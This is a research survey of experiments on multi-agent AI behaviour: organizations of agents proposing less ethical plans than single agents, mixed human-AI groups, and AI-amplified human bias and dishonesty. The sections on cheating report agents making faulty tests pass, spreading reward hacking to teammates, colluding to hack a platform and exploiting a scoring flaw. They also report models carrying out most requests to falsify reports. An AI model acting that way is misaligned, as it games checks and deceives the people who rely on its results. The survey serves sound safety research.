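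Role prompts, the instructions that give each agent its job, are harder to rule out as a cause of the gap. The single agent also got a list of the roles, so merely mentioning them doesn't cause it. But the single agent was responsible for the whole proposal, while a cost analyst in the organization wasn't. An agent told only to analyse costs might ignore ethics even with no colleagues. If so, the organization would have inherited a fault that a tester could find in that member alone. Testing this would require a baseline that the study lacks, in which each role works separately.

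Shen and colleagues designed all 12 tasks to put a business goal in conflict with ethics, so the gap of 2.92 points is not an estimate of what would happen in ordinary consulting, where many requests contain no such conflict. But the tasks do resemble situations in which regulators accused real companies of breaking the law.

Shen and colleagues argue that in some realistic scenarios, a single agent follows the developer's specification but an organization running on the same model doesn't. An earlier version of their paper was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, and the revised title replaces "Are" with "can be". The results for Opus 4.1 support the revised claim, but they can't establish the broader claim in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that many safety properties of individual agents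 don't carry over to groups.

### Results for the other models

The size of the gap depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Organization's ethics score compared with a single agent's | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Much lower on consultancy tasks, lower on both software tasks | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly equal on consultancy and sepsis tasks, lower on news | A few very unethical proposals on two consultancy tasks |
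| Claude Sonnet 4 | Much lower, according to the main text | The detailed results describe a gap only when agents had instructions to ignore ethics |
| GPT-4.1 | About the same | Both scores were low |
| GPT-5-mini | No clear gap | The organization often failed to send emails correctly |

On an ethics scale from 0 to 1, the organization scored 0.48 below a single agent on the consultancy tasks with Opus 4.1, and 0.05 below with Opus 4.5. On the sepsis task, the gap fell from 0.15 to 0.01. On the news task, single agents and organizations became more ethical by a similar amount, so the gap remained. Improving the individual model can therefore raise the group's score without closing the gap with a single agent.

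Anthropic reported testing Opus 4.5 for safe behaviour as an agent, especially in tasks that involve email, so Shen and colleagues suggest that the model had extra training for this. That could explain the consultancy results, since the consultancy's agents communicated by email. But the sepsis team used work tickets, and its gap closed too, so better behaviour over email can't be the whole explanation.

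The organization's advantage in business value nearly disappeared as well, falling from 0.55 to 0.06 on the consultancy tasks. This would be expected if both differences in Opus 4.1 came mainly from the organization's willingness to do what the client asked. The Opus 4.5 results therefore don't show that an organization can be much more effective than a single agent while staying equally ethical.

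The GPT results are weaker evidence about misalignment as the study defines it, because OpenAI didn't train its models to follow Claude's constitution. Judged by that constitution, GPT-4.1's organizations had the same faults as a single agent. GPT-5-mini's organizations worked too badly to be a good test. An outside summary, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026), concludes that only the choice of model meaningfully improved ethics. This is roughly right for organizations without malicious instructions, although the 90 sampled organizations also did better when fewer agents were told to ignore ethics.

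### Teams that dilute their best member's knowledge

The organizations' agents often responded to an objection with a compromise, keeping the plan but adding safeguards. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found a similar habit in teams with no roles or hierarchy. To test whether a team could do as well as its best member, the researchers, from Stanford, Emory and Apple, gave teams of four agents a problem to discuss for four rounds, then took a majority vote.

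Some of the tasks came from research on human teams. In one, a yacht has caught fire, and the team must rank 15 items by their importance for survival. Only one agent received the reasoning behind the experts' ranking. Even when the researchers told the team which agent was the expert and tuned the instructions to encourage deference, the team did substantially worse than the expert alone. Telling the team who the expert was helped only a little, so the team fell short mainly because the other agents didn't defer to the expert.

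The agents tended to settle on a position between the expert's view and their own. In an invented example, the expert ranks a mirror second and the three others rank it tenth. Averaging the four rankings equally puts it eighth. The team would have to give the expert's ranking at least seven eighths of the weight to end up within one place of it.

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different models on standard sets of difficult questions, in subjects such as science and mathematics. They measured how far a team fell short as

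$$\text{relative gap}=\frac{\text{best member's score}-\text{team's score}}{\text{best member's score}}$$

The gap is how far a team scores below its best member, as a percentage of that member's score. If the best member answers 80% of the questions correctly and the team answers 60%, the gap is 25%. The teams' gaps ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%. Larger teams did worse, and their scores were closer to their members' average score.

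Matching the best member's accuracy is a demanding standard, because a team can miss it and still beat its average member. Pappu and colleagues also chose teams whose members differed in ability, and some teams mixed recent models with much older ones. Such differences give a team more expertise to lose. The voting rule could also explain part of the loss, since three members who are wrong can outvote one who is right even without discussion. Pappu and colleagues cite a study by Choi and colleagues (2025) in which voting produced nearly all the benefit of debates between agents.

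Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that human teams reliably performed as well as their expert once they knew who it was. The human and AI teams were tested in different studies, so differences in procedure could explain some of the contrast between them. If the contrast holds, adding people to a team of AI agents might help the team use what its best member knows, provided that people also defer to an expert that is an AI agent.

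Compromise did help when one agent had instructions to sabotage the team. The team's performance hardly fell, because the other agents gave the saboteur's views limited weight too. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, by contrast, even a few agents with instructions to ignore ethics made the proposals worse. This may be because Pappu and colleagues' teams voted on an answer, so three members could outvote a saboteur, whereas a consultancy's proposal combines contributions from many agents and can include a harmful recommendation that a majority never supported.

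### Cheating and reporting

Agents can also cooperate to break rules. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) reported that collusion can emerge between AI agents in long interactions. OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined that incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

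Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how reward hacking spreads, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

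Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and no agent had seen another's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence that appeared only in the teams' instructions, stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated before seeing any work. When agents working alone received it, 30 of 68 cheated. A small difference in instructions can therefore look like an effect of the group, which is why the unequal responsibilities in Shen and colleagues' comparison matter.

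Contact with a teammate's cheating had a separate and larger effect. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This was partly because agents seemed to treat the label as permission. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Cheating probably remained common because the record also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

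Even when a reviewer rejects a cheat, other agents can still learn from it. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. It performed far better than the reviewers in Shen and colleagues' software teams, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

The effect varied with the model and the task. It appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 gpt-5.6-luna agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating spread to 30% of the agents within a few rounds if the honest agents stayed silent. On another, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

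Cheating carried over to new problems mainly within a conversation. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Replacing agents might therefore remove much of the effect, as long as the replacements don't see the old record.

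Agents in an experiment at Google DeepMind had a stronger reason to cheat. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents worked on maths problems, and each problem locked permanently to the first agent to submit a solution. Some agents exploited a flaw that let them claim problems with solutions containing no real mathematics, which left fewer problems for the honest agents. One agent saw others cheat without consequences and concluded that the threat in its instructions was a bluff.

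About a quarter of the agents objected to the cheating, although nobody had asked them to. One confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it, warned the others on a public board and filed a bug report. More agents objected than cheated, but each cheat still took a problem away from the honest agents. Vaid, who cites the underlying study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), notes that the agents who reported the cheating had no tools to stop it.

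Vaid's experiments suggest that the timing of a warning also matters. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat.

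## Experiments on groups that mix people and AI agents

Almost all the experiments described so far used only AI agents, so they can't show how people and agents respond to each other. Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 put both in the same groups. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), members earned money for describing a picture the same way as a partner. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), members chose between two roads for a daily commute. In the other two experiments, members worked on each other's texts: short stories in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), and statements about red meat and disease in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*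 (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026).

| Experiment | Seats per group | Share of agents | Mixed groups | Model | What people knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 24 | 12.5%, 33.3%, 50%, 75% | 1 at each share, plus 3 variants at 33.3% | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | A partner might be an AI |
| Ezaki and colleagues | 20 | 25%, 50%, 75% | 8 at each share | gpt-5.4-mini | Some players were AIs, but not how many |
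| Shiiku and colleagues | 25 | About half | 1, judging by the number of contributions | GPT-4o | Not which stories came from an AI |
| Gaubert and colleagues | 25 | Half | 1 | Grok-4-Fast | Not which statements came from an AI |

The number of groups matters more than the number of people, because members of a group influence each other. If one group of 24 happens to agree early on, all 24 members will look alike at the end, but another group might turn out differently. Only Ezaki and colleagues ran several mixed groups at each proportion of AI agents, so their results are the most reliable of the four.

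These experiments mostly measure whether a group agrees, how varied its work is, and how well it shares a limited resource. None of them used agents known to break a moral rule or a developer's specification when working alone, so the experiments can't show, for example, whether human colleagues would have stopped the AI consultancy's plan for the bank.

### Agreeing on a description

Chen and colleagues showed every member of a group the same tangram, a figure that is made of flat geometric pieces and can look like an animal or a person. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired the members at random, and each described the tangram in one sentence without seeing the partner's description. Each then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. The people came from Chinese universities, wrote in English, and earned more for higher scores.

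Chen and colleagues measured consensus as the average similarity between all members' final descriptions:

| Agents among the 24 members | Final consensus | Compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 | |
| 3 | 0.75 | 8.0% higher |
| 8 | 0.53 | 23.1% lower |
| 12 | 0.59 | 14.5% lower |
| 18 | 0.725 | 4% higher |

Their explanation starts from the agents being copies of one model. Before any interaction, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than the people's. With three agents, an agent's partner was a person about 91% of the time, so the agents had little chance to reinforce each other's descriptions and adapted to the people. With 18 agents, a person's partner was an agent about 78% of the time, and the people adapted to the agents. With eight or 12 agents, neither side fully adapted to the other, and two ways of describing the figure competed.

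The two groups that agreed most had very different descriptions. The group with three agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". An AI rater scored each description from 0 to 1 on how much it compared the figure to something in the real world. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18.

The agents also changed their wording less than the people did, especially in the first 20 rounds. In DeGroot's model of discussion, members who listen to others less than others listen to them gain influence, and something similar seems to have happened here. For the group with eight agents, Chen and colleagues estimated the agents' contribution to the wording of the final descriptions at 60.7%, after correcting for the number of agents. This means that an average agent contributed roughly one and a half times as much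 as an average person.

To test whether the agents' steadiness matters, the researchers ran two more groups with eight agents. In one, they told the agents to keep their own wording. Consensus fell by a further 9.6%, and the agents' influence on the group's ideas, relative to their influence on its words, more than doubled. In the other, they told the agents to imitate their partners. Consensus stayed about as low as before, but the agents' relative influence on ideas fell by 43%. Agents that don't adapt to their partners can therefore influence a group's ideas while making it harder for the group to agree.

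### How far one group can be trusted

Chen and colleagues report very small p-values for the differences in consensus, but their tests treat members of the same group as independent. Because there was only one group for each share of agents, luck could explain some of the differences. The 8% rise with three agents is the least certain, because another all-human group might easily have also scored 0.75.

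The evidence that consensus falls with eight agents is stronger. Consensus was low in all three groups that had eight agents running on the larger model, although the agents' instructions differed. But when Chen and colleagues used a smaller version of the model, consensus reached 0.725 in a group with eight agents. They attribute this to the smaller model's inconsistent wording from round to round, which left the people free to agree among themselves. So there is probably no fixed share of agents at which groups stop agreeing.

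Part of the recovery with 18 agents comes from how the researchers measured consensus. A group of 24 has 276 pairs of members, and with 18 agents, 153 of those pairs consist of two agents, which were alike from the start. The group would therefore have scored fairly high even if the people had ignored the agents. But in every group with at least eight agents running on the larger model under neutral instructions, people moved further towards the agents' first descriptions than the agents moved towards the people's.

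Whether any of this is misalignment depends on the standard. A tangram has no correct description, so a group that moves from rabbits to triangles has only changed what it agrees on. Chen and colleagues argue, but didn't test, that lists of shapes are harder for newcomers to learn and less efficient to use, which could make them a worse convention. The goal of the game is to match one's partners, and by that standard the groups with eight and 12 agents did worse than the all-human group. This failure to coordinate could be a fault that emerged from mixing people and agents, since people could agree with each other and the agents were already alike.

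### Resistance and yielding

After the game, people looked back at nine of their own rounds, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. In groups that were up to half AI, people were less willing when they thought the partner was an AI, but in the group with 18 agents they were more willing. When Chen and colleagues pooled the groups, judging a partner to be an AI lowered willingness by about half a point on a five-point scale, and people were more willing to adopt descriptions closer to what most of the group was writing.

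Chen and colleagues conclude that people at first resist descriptions that seem to come from an AI, then gradually give in to pressure to conform. The evidence for "gradually" is weak, because they compared different groups rather than tracking the same people's willingness over time, and the group with 18 agents had only six people. People also gave their ratings after the game, and some may have guessed that an AI wrote a description because they disliked it. The pay also gave people a good reason to copy the most common wording, whoever had written it.

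The six people in the group with 18 agents agreed less with the final description than the people in the group with three agents did. If alignment means doing what the human members want, this is the clearest sign of misalignment in the experiment. An outside observer could easily miss it, because both groups reached a strong consensus.

Chen and colleagues' agents had no information about whether their partner was a person. Agents that do have this information might also favour their own kind. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested 12 models and found that they conformed to an unlabelled majority 13.3% of the time and to a majority labelled as AI 17.4% of the time. But the rate was almost as high, 16.4%, when the majority shared only an arbitrary group label with the model, so most of the effect may come from sharing any label. No people took part in that study. If both effects appear in the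 same group, telling all members which of them are AIs could protect people from the agents' influence but make it harder for people and agents to agree.

### Why one warning can crowd a road

In the description game, members gain by doing the same thing. In Ezaki and colleagues' game, they gain by spreading out. There are two identical roads, and if $n$ of $N$ commuters take a road, the trip takes

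$$20 + 80\,\frac{n}{N}$$

minutes. An even split gives everyone a trip of 60 minutes, while a road that everyone takes needs 100.

Every morning, all commuters receive the same traffic message. One version only names the road that was less crowded the day before. Another also warns that many drivers are expected to see the message and switch to that road, so it may become congested.

Suppose that nine of 20 agents took road A yesterday and 11 took road B. Today's message names A and adds the warning. An agent that expects the others to switch to A should take B. If all 20 believe the forecast and reason this way, they all take B, which makes the forecast false. Each agent's trip takes 100 minutes, and A is empty. An agent that had ignored the warning and taken A would have arrived in 24 minutes. The next day's message names A again, and the same reasoning applies.

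This is close to what happened in groups of 50 agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini. With the warning, about 96% of the agents crowded onto one road, and the average trip rose from 64 minutes to 95. All ten groups stayed that way for 100 rounds, although each agent could see that its own recent trips had been slow. When the message also gave the previous day's travel times for both roads, the average fell only to 86 minutes.

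Agents that received no message also reacted alike, but the crowding took a different form. Nearly all of them changed roads every morning, so the crowd moved back and forth and the average trip took 96 minutes. The warning is therefore one of several triggers for a problem that comes from many agents reacting alike. In groups of 20, trips took 65 minutes when five agents received the warning and the rest received the previous day's travel times. They took 71 minutes when all 20 received the travel times and 95 minutes when all 20 received the warning.

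The effect varied with the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the recommended road more often after the warning, but they never settled permanently on the other road, and their trips became only three to five minutes longer. When gpt-5.4-mini reasoned before answering, the warning still lengthened trips, but only to 70–75 minutes. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, did worse with reasoning. At its default setting, its groups stayed stuck on one road even without the warning. A better model or more reasoning won't necessarily solve this problem, because reasoning more carefully about what others will do helps little if the others reason the same way.

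### People in the same traffic

Ezaki and colleagues first ran 12 rooms of 20 people each. Six rooms received the message with the warning, and the other six received the previous day's travel times. All 12 rooms stayed close to an even split and trips averaged about 62 minutes, which is what 20 independent coin flips would produce.

The people responded differently from each other, though not all of them sensibly. Some usually took the recommended road, others usually avoided it, and on average they took it 51% of the time. Only 11 of the 120 people who saw the warning took the recommended road on fewer than 10% of days, compared with 98 of 100 agents in groups of the same size. This fits Hemmatian and colleagues' condition that members should err on different cases. The comparison isn't quite fair to the agents, though, because they were asked to consider how others might react and the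 people weren't.

In the 24 mixed rooms, everyone received the warning. The people knew that some players were AIs, and the agents weren't told that any players were people. The table also gives the earlier results for all-human and all-agent rooms:

| Agents among the 20 players | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Average for the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 min | | 62 min |
| 5 | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
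| 10 | 57 min | 67 min | 62 min |
| 15 | 44 min | 80 min | 71 min |
| 20 | | 96 min | 96 min |

The agents avoided the recommended road almost as completely in mixed rooms as they did in rooms with only agents. The people adapted to the agents: in rooms with 15 agents, people took the recommended road 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% of the time in the last ten.

With ten agents, the people could make up for the agents' behaviour almost completely by taking the other road, but with 15 they couldn't. If all 15 agents take one road, the best the five people can do is take the other. The agents' trips then take 80 minutes and the people's take 40, for an average of 70. The rooms' actual average was 71, so the people came close to the best result that the agents' choices allowed.

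People did this with little idea of how many players were AIs. At the end, they guessed on average that AIs made up 63%, 67% and 69% of players, when the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%. They could have learned to do it from their own trips alone. They changed roads after 73% of slow days and 22% of fast ones, and with 15 agents playing, the recommended road was nearly always fast.

### The order in which people arrived

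Ezaki and colleagues didn't assign people to rooms entirely at random. They filled the rooms that needed the most people first, so early arrivals tended to join rooms with five agents and later ones tended to join rooms with 15. Early arrivals may differ from late ones, and waiting times may have differed too. A server fault stopped two of the 24 rooms, and four others never formed. The researchers had already seen some results when they arranged further attempts at these six. They caution that these problems limit how confidently anyone can attribute the differences between rooms to the number of agents.

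The statistical support also depends on assuming that the experiment's eight blocks of rooms are independent. Each block had one room of each type, and in all eight the imbalance between the roads was greater with 15 agents than with five. Under that assumption, the p-value is 0.004. But some blocks shared recruitment periods, and treating those blocks as linked raises the p-value to 0.06 or 0.25, depending on how the researchers group them. These are the lowest values possible with so few independent groups, so they reflect a lack of data rather than mixed results.

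The order of arrival seems unlikely to explain the crowding. Every room with 15 agents was more unbalanced than every room with five or ten. In those rooms, all 15 agents took the same road in 80% of rounds, so the five people could not have produced an even split whatever they chose. The order of arrival could more plausibly have affected how quickly people learned to take the emptier road, since that depends on who the people were.

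### Who loses when agents crowd together

This is the clearest case of misalignment in the four experiments, if we judge alignment by what the agents' users want. The experimenters told each agent that travel time mattered to it, and a person who sent an agent to choose a road would want a short trip. With 15 agents in the room, those users would have spent 80 minutes traveling when another road took about 40.

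In rooms with five agents, the agents avoided the recommended road just as they did elsewhere, but people took it instead, and both kinds of player averaged 61 minutes. When 15 agents share this habit, travel takes 20 minutes longer than it would with an even split. A tester could see the habit in one agent, but testing that agent among people would hardly reveal the delay, which depends on how many others have the habit. The fault is therefore emergent if the standard is travel time. Adding people partly cancelled it compared with the all-agent rooms.

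A room's average doesn't show who is worse off. With 15 agents, people had much faster trips than in all-human rooms, because the agents left a road nearly empty. Ezaki and colleagues point out that if the agents' losses fall on the people who delegate decisions to them, a better overall average could hide those people's disadvantage. People travelling alongside the agents would have no reason to report the problem and might even want more agents to join. If the standard is equal treatment of all travellers, the room with 15 agents fails badly, although nobody treated anyone unfairly on purpose.

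### Variety in stories

The commuters did badly when they were too alike, and Shiiku and colleagues found that stories by AI agents became more alike over time. They placed the same short story at each of 25 positions in a square grid. It was about a man who can't find his key because his cat has been playing with it. In each of 25 rounds, a new person or agent at each position read the stories at neighbouring positions, chose one and elaborated on it creatively. Nobody took part twice, so people couldn't learn or change their minds between rounds.

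The researchers measured diversity by how little the stories' vocabularies overlapped. The AI-only network began with the most diverse stories, but its diversity fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mixed network's diversity started about as low as the human-only network's, rose by 0.098 and ended highest. The agents tended to abandon the original plot and drift towards similar themes, with words such as "celestial" and "dreams", while people kept John, the cat and the keys from the original. Later writers in the mixed network therefore had both kinds of material to build on.

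A separate group of people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. Stories from the AI-only network averaged 3.6, those from the human-only network 2.5 and those from the mixed network 2.3. The AI-only network scored highest even as its range of stories narrowed, so it would suit someone who wanted one good story. Someone who wanted many different stories might eventually prefer the mixed network.

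It is also unclear how much of the diversity comes from interaction. People and agents use different words, so a set of stories written half by people and half by agents would be diverse even if neither side had read the other's work. A baseline without interaction between people and agents would be a sample drawn equally from the human-only and AI-only networks, but Shiiku and colleagues don't report the diversity of such a sample. The numbers of participants and model calls also imply that people wrote about 41% of the stories in the mixed network, although the paper describes an even split.

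A larger study of the same kind, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, included 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots. It also found that AI-only networks lost diversity over time and that mixed networks had the most. People in mixed networks wrote more diverse stories than people who interacted only with other people, which couldn't happen if mixing only combined two styles without changing how people wrote. Networks that combined different AI models, such as GPT and Claude, gained some of the same diversity, so part of the benefit comes from having different kinds of writers and doesn't depend on including people.

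The larger study concludes that "human–AI misalignment" can be productive, but it uses "misalignment" only to mean that people and AI differ. Less varied stories are a failure only if someone wanted variety. The word-guessing game in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* is easier to judge, because players tried to find a hidden word and the software scored how close in meaning their guesses were to it. The mixed groups' higher scores were therefore an improvement by a standard fixed in advance.

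### Disagreement about red meat

Gaubert and colleagues used a similar grid to study opinions on whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. They filled the 25 positions with a mix of statements, for example 14 in favour and 11 opposed. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position chose the neighbouring statement that the group would most likely agree with, then reworded it to reflect the group's views.

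An AI model labelled each statement as +1 if it supported the claim, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral or gave both sides. The variance of these labels measured polarization. It started at 0.99, for a split of 14 to 11. By the last round it had fallen to 0.45 in the human-only network, 0.36 on average in the AI-only networks and 0.20 in the mixed network. Participants' agreement with their neighbours was also highest in the mixed network.

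Gaubert and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and the variation among their AI-only networks supports that caution. They ran the AI-only version 21 times, and the 95% confidence interval for its average was 0.22 to 0.49, which implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 0.3. They ran the mixed and human-only networks only once each. If those networks vary as much as the AI-only ones, results of 0.20 and 0.45 could easily come from the same kind of network.

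The evidence for an effect is stronger for the agents' instructions than for the mix of members. Final polarization averaged 0.57 when AI agents chose and revised statements according to their own opinion, compared with 0.36 when they went by the group's likely view. The researchers ran each version 21 times, so chance is a less likely explanation. A platform might therefore reduce visible disagreement by telling its agents to find common ground, whether or not people took part.

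Lower polarization means only that the statements differed less, not that opinions improved. In the mixed network, statements opposing the claim disappeared. A network with 18 supportive statements and seven neutral ones would have a polarization of 0.20, and so would one with 18 neutral statements and seven supportive ones, so the measure doesn't show which position was most common. The researchers didn't compare the group's answers with medical evidence, so the change could have made them more or less accurate. If the standard were that both sides should get a hearing, losing one of them would be a fault.

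Gaubert and colleagues suggest that the agents may have acted as mediators, or may have only added useful randomness, as simple bots did in an experiment by Shirado and Christakis (2017). They had only one mixed network, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

### Do people correct agents or follow them?

In the road game, adding people reduced the harm that the agents did as a group. In the description game, people in groups with many agents adopted the agents' way of speaking. In both games, people adjusted a great deal to the agents, which adjusted much less to them. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe machines as more persistent than people, which fits these language-model agents fairly well, although other experiments have found such agents quick to follow a majority.

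The two games differed in what they rewarded. The description game pays players for matching, so adjusting to a steady partner means copying it, while in the road game a road is faster when others avoid it, so adjusting means doing the opposite. The pressure to match that let Flint and colleagues' agents settle on a biased word also affects people, at least when they earn money by matching. The other two experiments loosely fit this pattern: variety grew in the mixed network when Shiiku and colleagues asked participants to add their own ideas, and shrank when Gaubert and colleagues asked participants to express the group's view.

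Four experiments with different tasks and models can't establish this explanation. A direct test would keep the people, the agents and the task the same and change only the reward. For example, researchers could run the description game and pay people in some groups for matching their partners and people in other groups for writing something their partners hadn't thought of. If the explanation is right, people should move toward the agents' descriptions in the first case and away from them in the second.

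People in the road game also had quick and accurate feedback. A commuter who followed the agents onto the crowded road knew within seconds that the trip had taken 80 minutes, and lost a little money. People don't get such feedback on many of the faults that concern AI safety researchers. A hiring panel that accepts an agent's unfair preference for candidates from a famous university may never find out how the rejected candidates would have done, and the harm falls on those candidates. If the panel also values agreement, its situation is much closer to that of the people who learned to describe a rabbit as a set of triangles.

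## Experiments on how AI changes the conduct of the people who use it

In the mixed groups, people adjusted to the agents they were playing with. Several experiments tested whether using AI also changes how people make decisions alone, give instructions and deal with one another. If it does, a fault in a model could spread to groups that the model isn't part of.

### A bias that passed from people to a model and back

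*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment with three linked stages. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. More than half of this bias came from the first quarter of the trials, so people largely corrected it with practice.

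In the second stage, the researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, half of which were more sad. The model classified 65% of the new sets as more sad.

In the third stage, 50 new people first judged sets alone and showed no overall bias. They then judged 300 more sets with the model's help. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could change their own. "More sad" made up 51% of the answers they gave before seeing the model's in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. Measured against the true mix of faces, the model had amplified the bias of the people it learned from, and the new people then picked up most of the model's bias.

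The model exaggerated the lean because its training data were inconsistent. People's answers were correct only 63% of the time, so the faces were often a poor guide to what a person would say. When a face doesn't indicate which answer to expect, a model makes the fewest errors by predicting the more common one. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation with two artificial sets of answers. When they switched 3% of otherwise correct answers to "more sad", the model's lean was also 3 points. When the answers were random but 53% were "more sad", the model gave that answer every time.

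A chain made up only of people didn't amplify the bias. People who studied the first group's answers then judged 55% of new sets more sad, which wasn't significantly different from the first group. Another 50 people worked with those answers and picked up no detectable lean. This comparison changes two things at once, however, because the model's answers were more biased than the people's and participants also knew which they were seeing. The researchers therefore ran two more versions with false labels:

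| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Rise in "more sad" answers from baseline | How often they changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It's an AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Model | It's a person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | It's an AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | It's a person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

The label mainly affected whether people immediately deferred to the advice, while the answers themselves had more effect on the bias that people developed over time. Telling people that advice comes from an AI may therefore increase its influence, at least on a task they expect a computer to do well. In the picture-description game, however, people were mostly less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it.

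### Accurate advice and biased images

People's judgment can also improve after they work with an accurate program. In a second experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One program always gave the correct figure, while another was about 25 points too high on average. After working with the biased program, people's estimates were 2.7 points too high, up from 0.6 at the start. After working with the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Both effects were larger in follow-up studies where people worked with one program for longer.

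People reported that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was the same. Someone who doesn't notice an influence is unlikely to correct for it. Asking users whether an AI system has affected their judgment would probably miss some of its effect.

A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of a financial manager. Participants looked at six photographs, one of which showed a White man, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the White man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%. There is no exact correct figure for this task, but the participants who saw the generated images moved further towards the generator's exaggerated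 picture of the profession.

Glickman and Sharot describe their results as a feedback loop, but they measured only one pass through it in the face experiment. To complete the loop, they would have had to train a second model on the third group's answers. The bias could then have kept growing or levelled off, depending on how much of it was fed back on each pass, as in the feedback formula.

### Dishonesty that nobody spells out

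People in the face experiment already had a slight bias, but delegating a task to a machine can lead to dishonesty even when the person rarely lies and the machine has no goal of its own. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a standard measure of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a 6 instead of a 2 earned them four extra cents.

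Some people reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. Others instructed a simple program. Of those who wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6", about 75% asked for honest reports. Of those who chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program on, about 50% chose the honest set. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. The results were similar in a second study where people could choose whether to delegate.

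With the dial, a false report can come about without anyone deciding on it. The ten rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, and the most anyone could earn was 60. Suppose someone picks the middle position, so the program's target is a total of about 47. The program changes randomly chosen reports until the ten add up to that total. The person never said that a 3 should become a 5, and nothing in the program represents the difference between a true report and a false one.

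The person still bears some responsibility, because in a separate check, people could generally predict how a program would behave after training on each set of examples. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them profit from a lie without having to state it.

Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would be classed as honest 14% of the time. The 15% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people were trying to be honest. The main results also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, so the dial did increase cheating.

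### When the helper doesn't refuse

People now usually instruct AI systems in ordinary language, as they would an employee. In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, both for a human helper and for a machine. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and this share did not differ significantly between instructions for humans and instructions for machines.

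Language models carried out requests for full cheating more often than human helpers did. The models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in a similar task about reporting taxable income. Human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money.

Of the 390 people, 55 (about 14 in every 100) asked the machine to cheat fully. Human helpers who complied 25% to 40% of the time would turn those 14 requests into four to six cases of full cheating, while models that complied 95% of the time would produce 13. Replacing human helpers with models would therefore more than double the cheating, even if nobody asked for more of it, because models would refuse fewer requests.

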